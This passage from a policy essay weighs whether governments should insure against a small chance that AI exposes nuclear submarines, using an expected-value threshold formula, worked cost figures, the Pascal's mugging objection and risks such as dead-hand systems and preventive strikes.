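If the chance of exposure is estimated at 1%, a forecaster should say that it probably won't happen, but a defence planner may still have good reason to spend money preparing for it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger the possible disaster, the smaller the probability that deserves attention. It compares AI with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when NASA dismissed the warnings of Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and planners who must make a choice have to work with rough expert judgement.

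Insurance is worth buying, in expected terms, when the chance of the loss exceeds

*C* / (*rL*),

where *C* is the cost of the insurance, *L* the size of the loss and *r* the share of the loss that the insurance prevents. Suppose that losing the submarines' concealment would do $10 trillion of damage on average, counting the higher risk of war. A $5 billion programme to look for new signatures on a country's own boats, which prevented a tenth of that damage, would pay for itself if the chance of exposure were above 0.5%. A $200 billion new missile force that prevented half of the damage would need a chance above 4%. With an estimate of 1.1%, a government should fund the search but not, for this reason alone, the missiles.

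Governments often don't buy even cheap protection. Generous and colleagues note that they have long been deeply reluctant to spend money guarding against threats that might never materialise.

The usual objection to acting on small probabilities is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Whether the objection applies to submarine detection depends on the row of the table. An estimated chance of several per cent that there is an unnoticed effect is an ordinary risk, of the kind people insure their houses against. A chance below one in 10,000 that seawater will turn out to be transparent to radar is not worth a programme, since planners could invent any number of equally unlikely threats.

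Some precautions could also be worse than the threat. Goldstein and Salib warn that states afraid of losing their deterrent might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A system that added a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental nuclear war each year would add about 1% over ten years, roughly equal to the chance of exposure in the example.

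Fear could also prompt an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough might tempt rivals to act first, and recalls that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. A state would have a much stronger motive to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, or to strike, if it believed the system was certain to find its submarines than if it put the chance at a few per cent.
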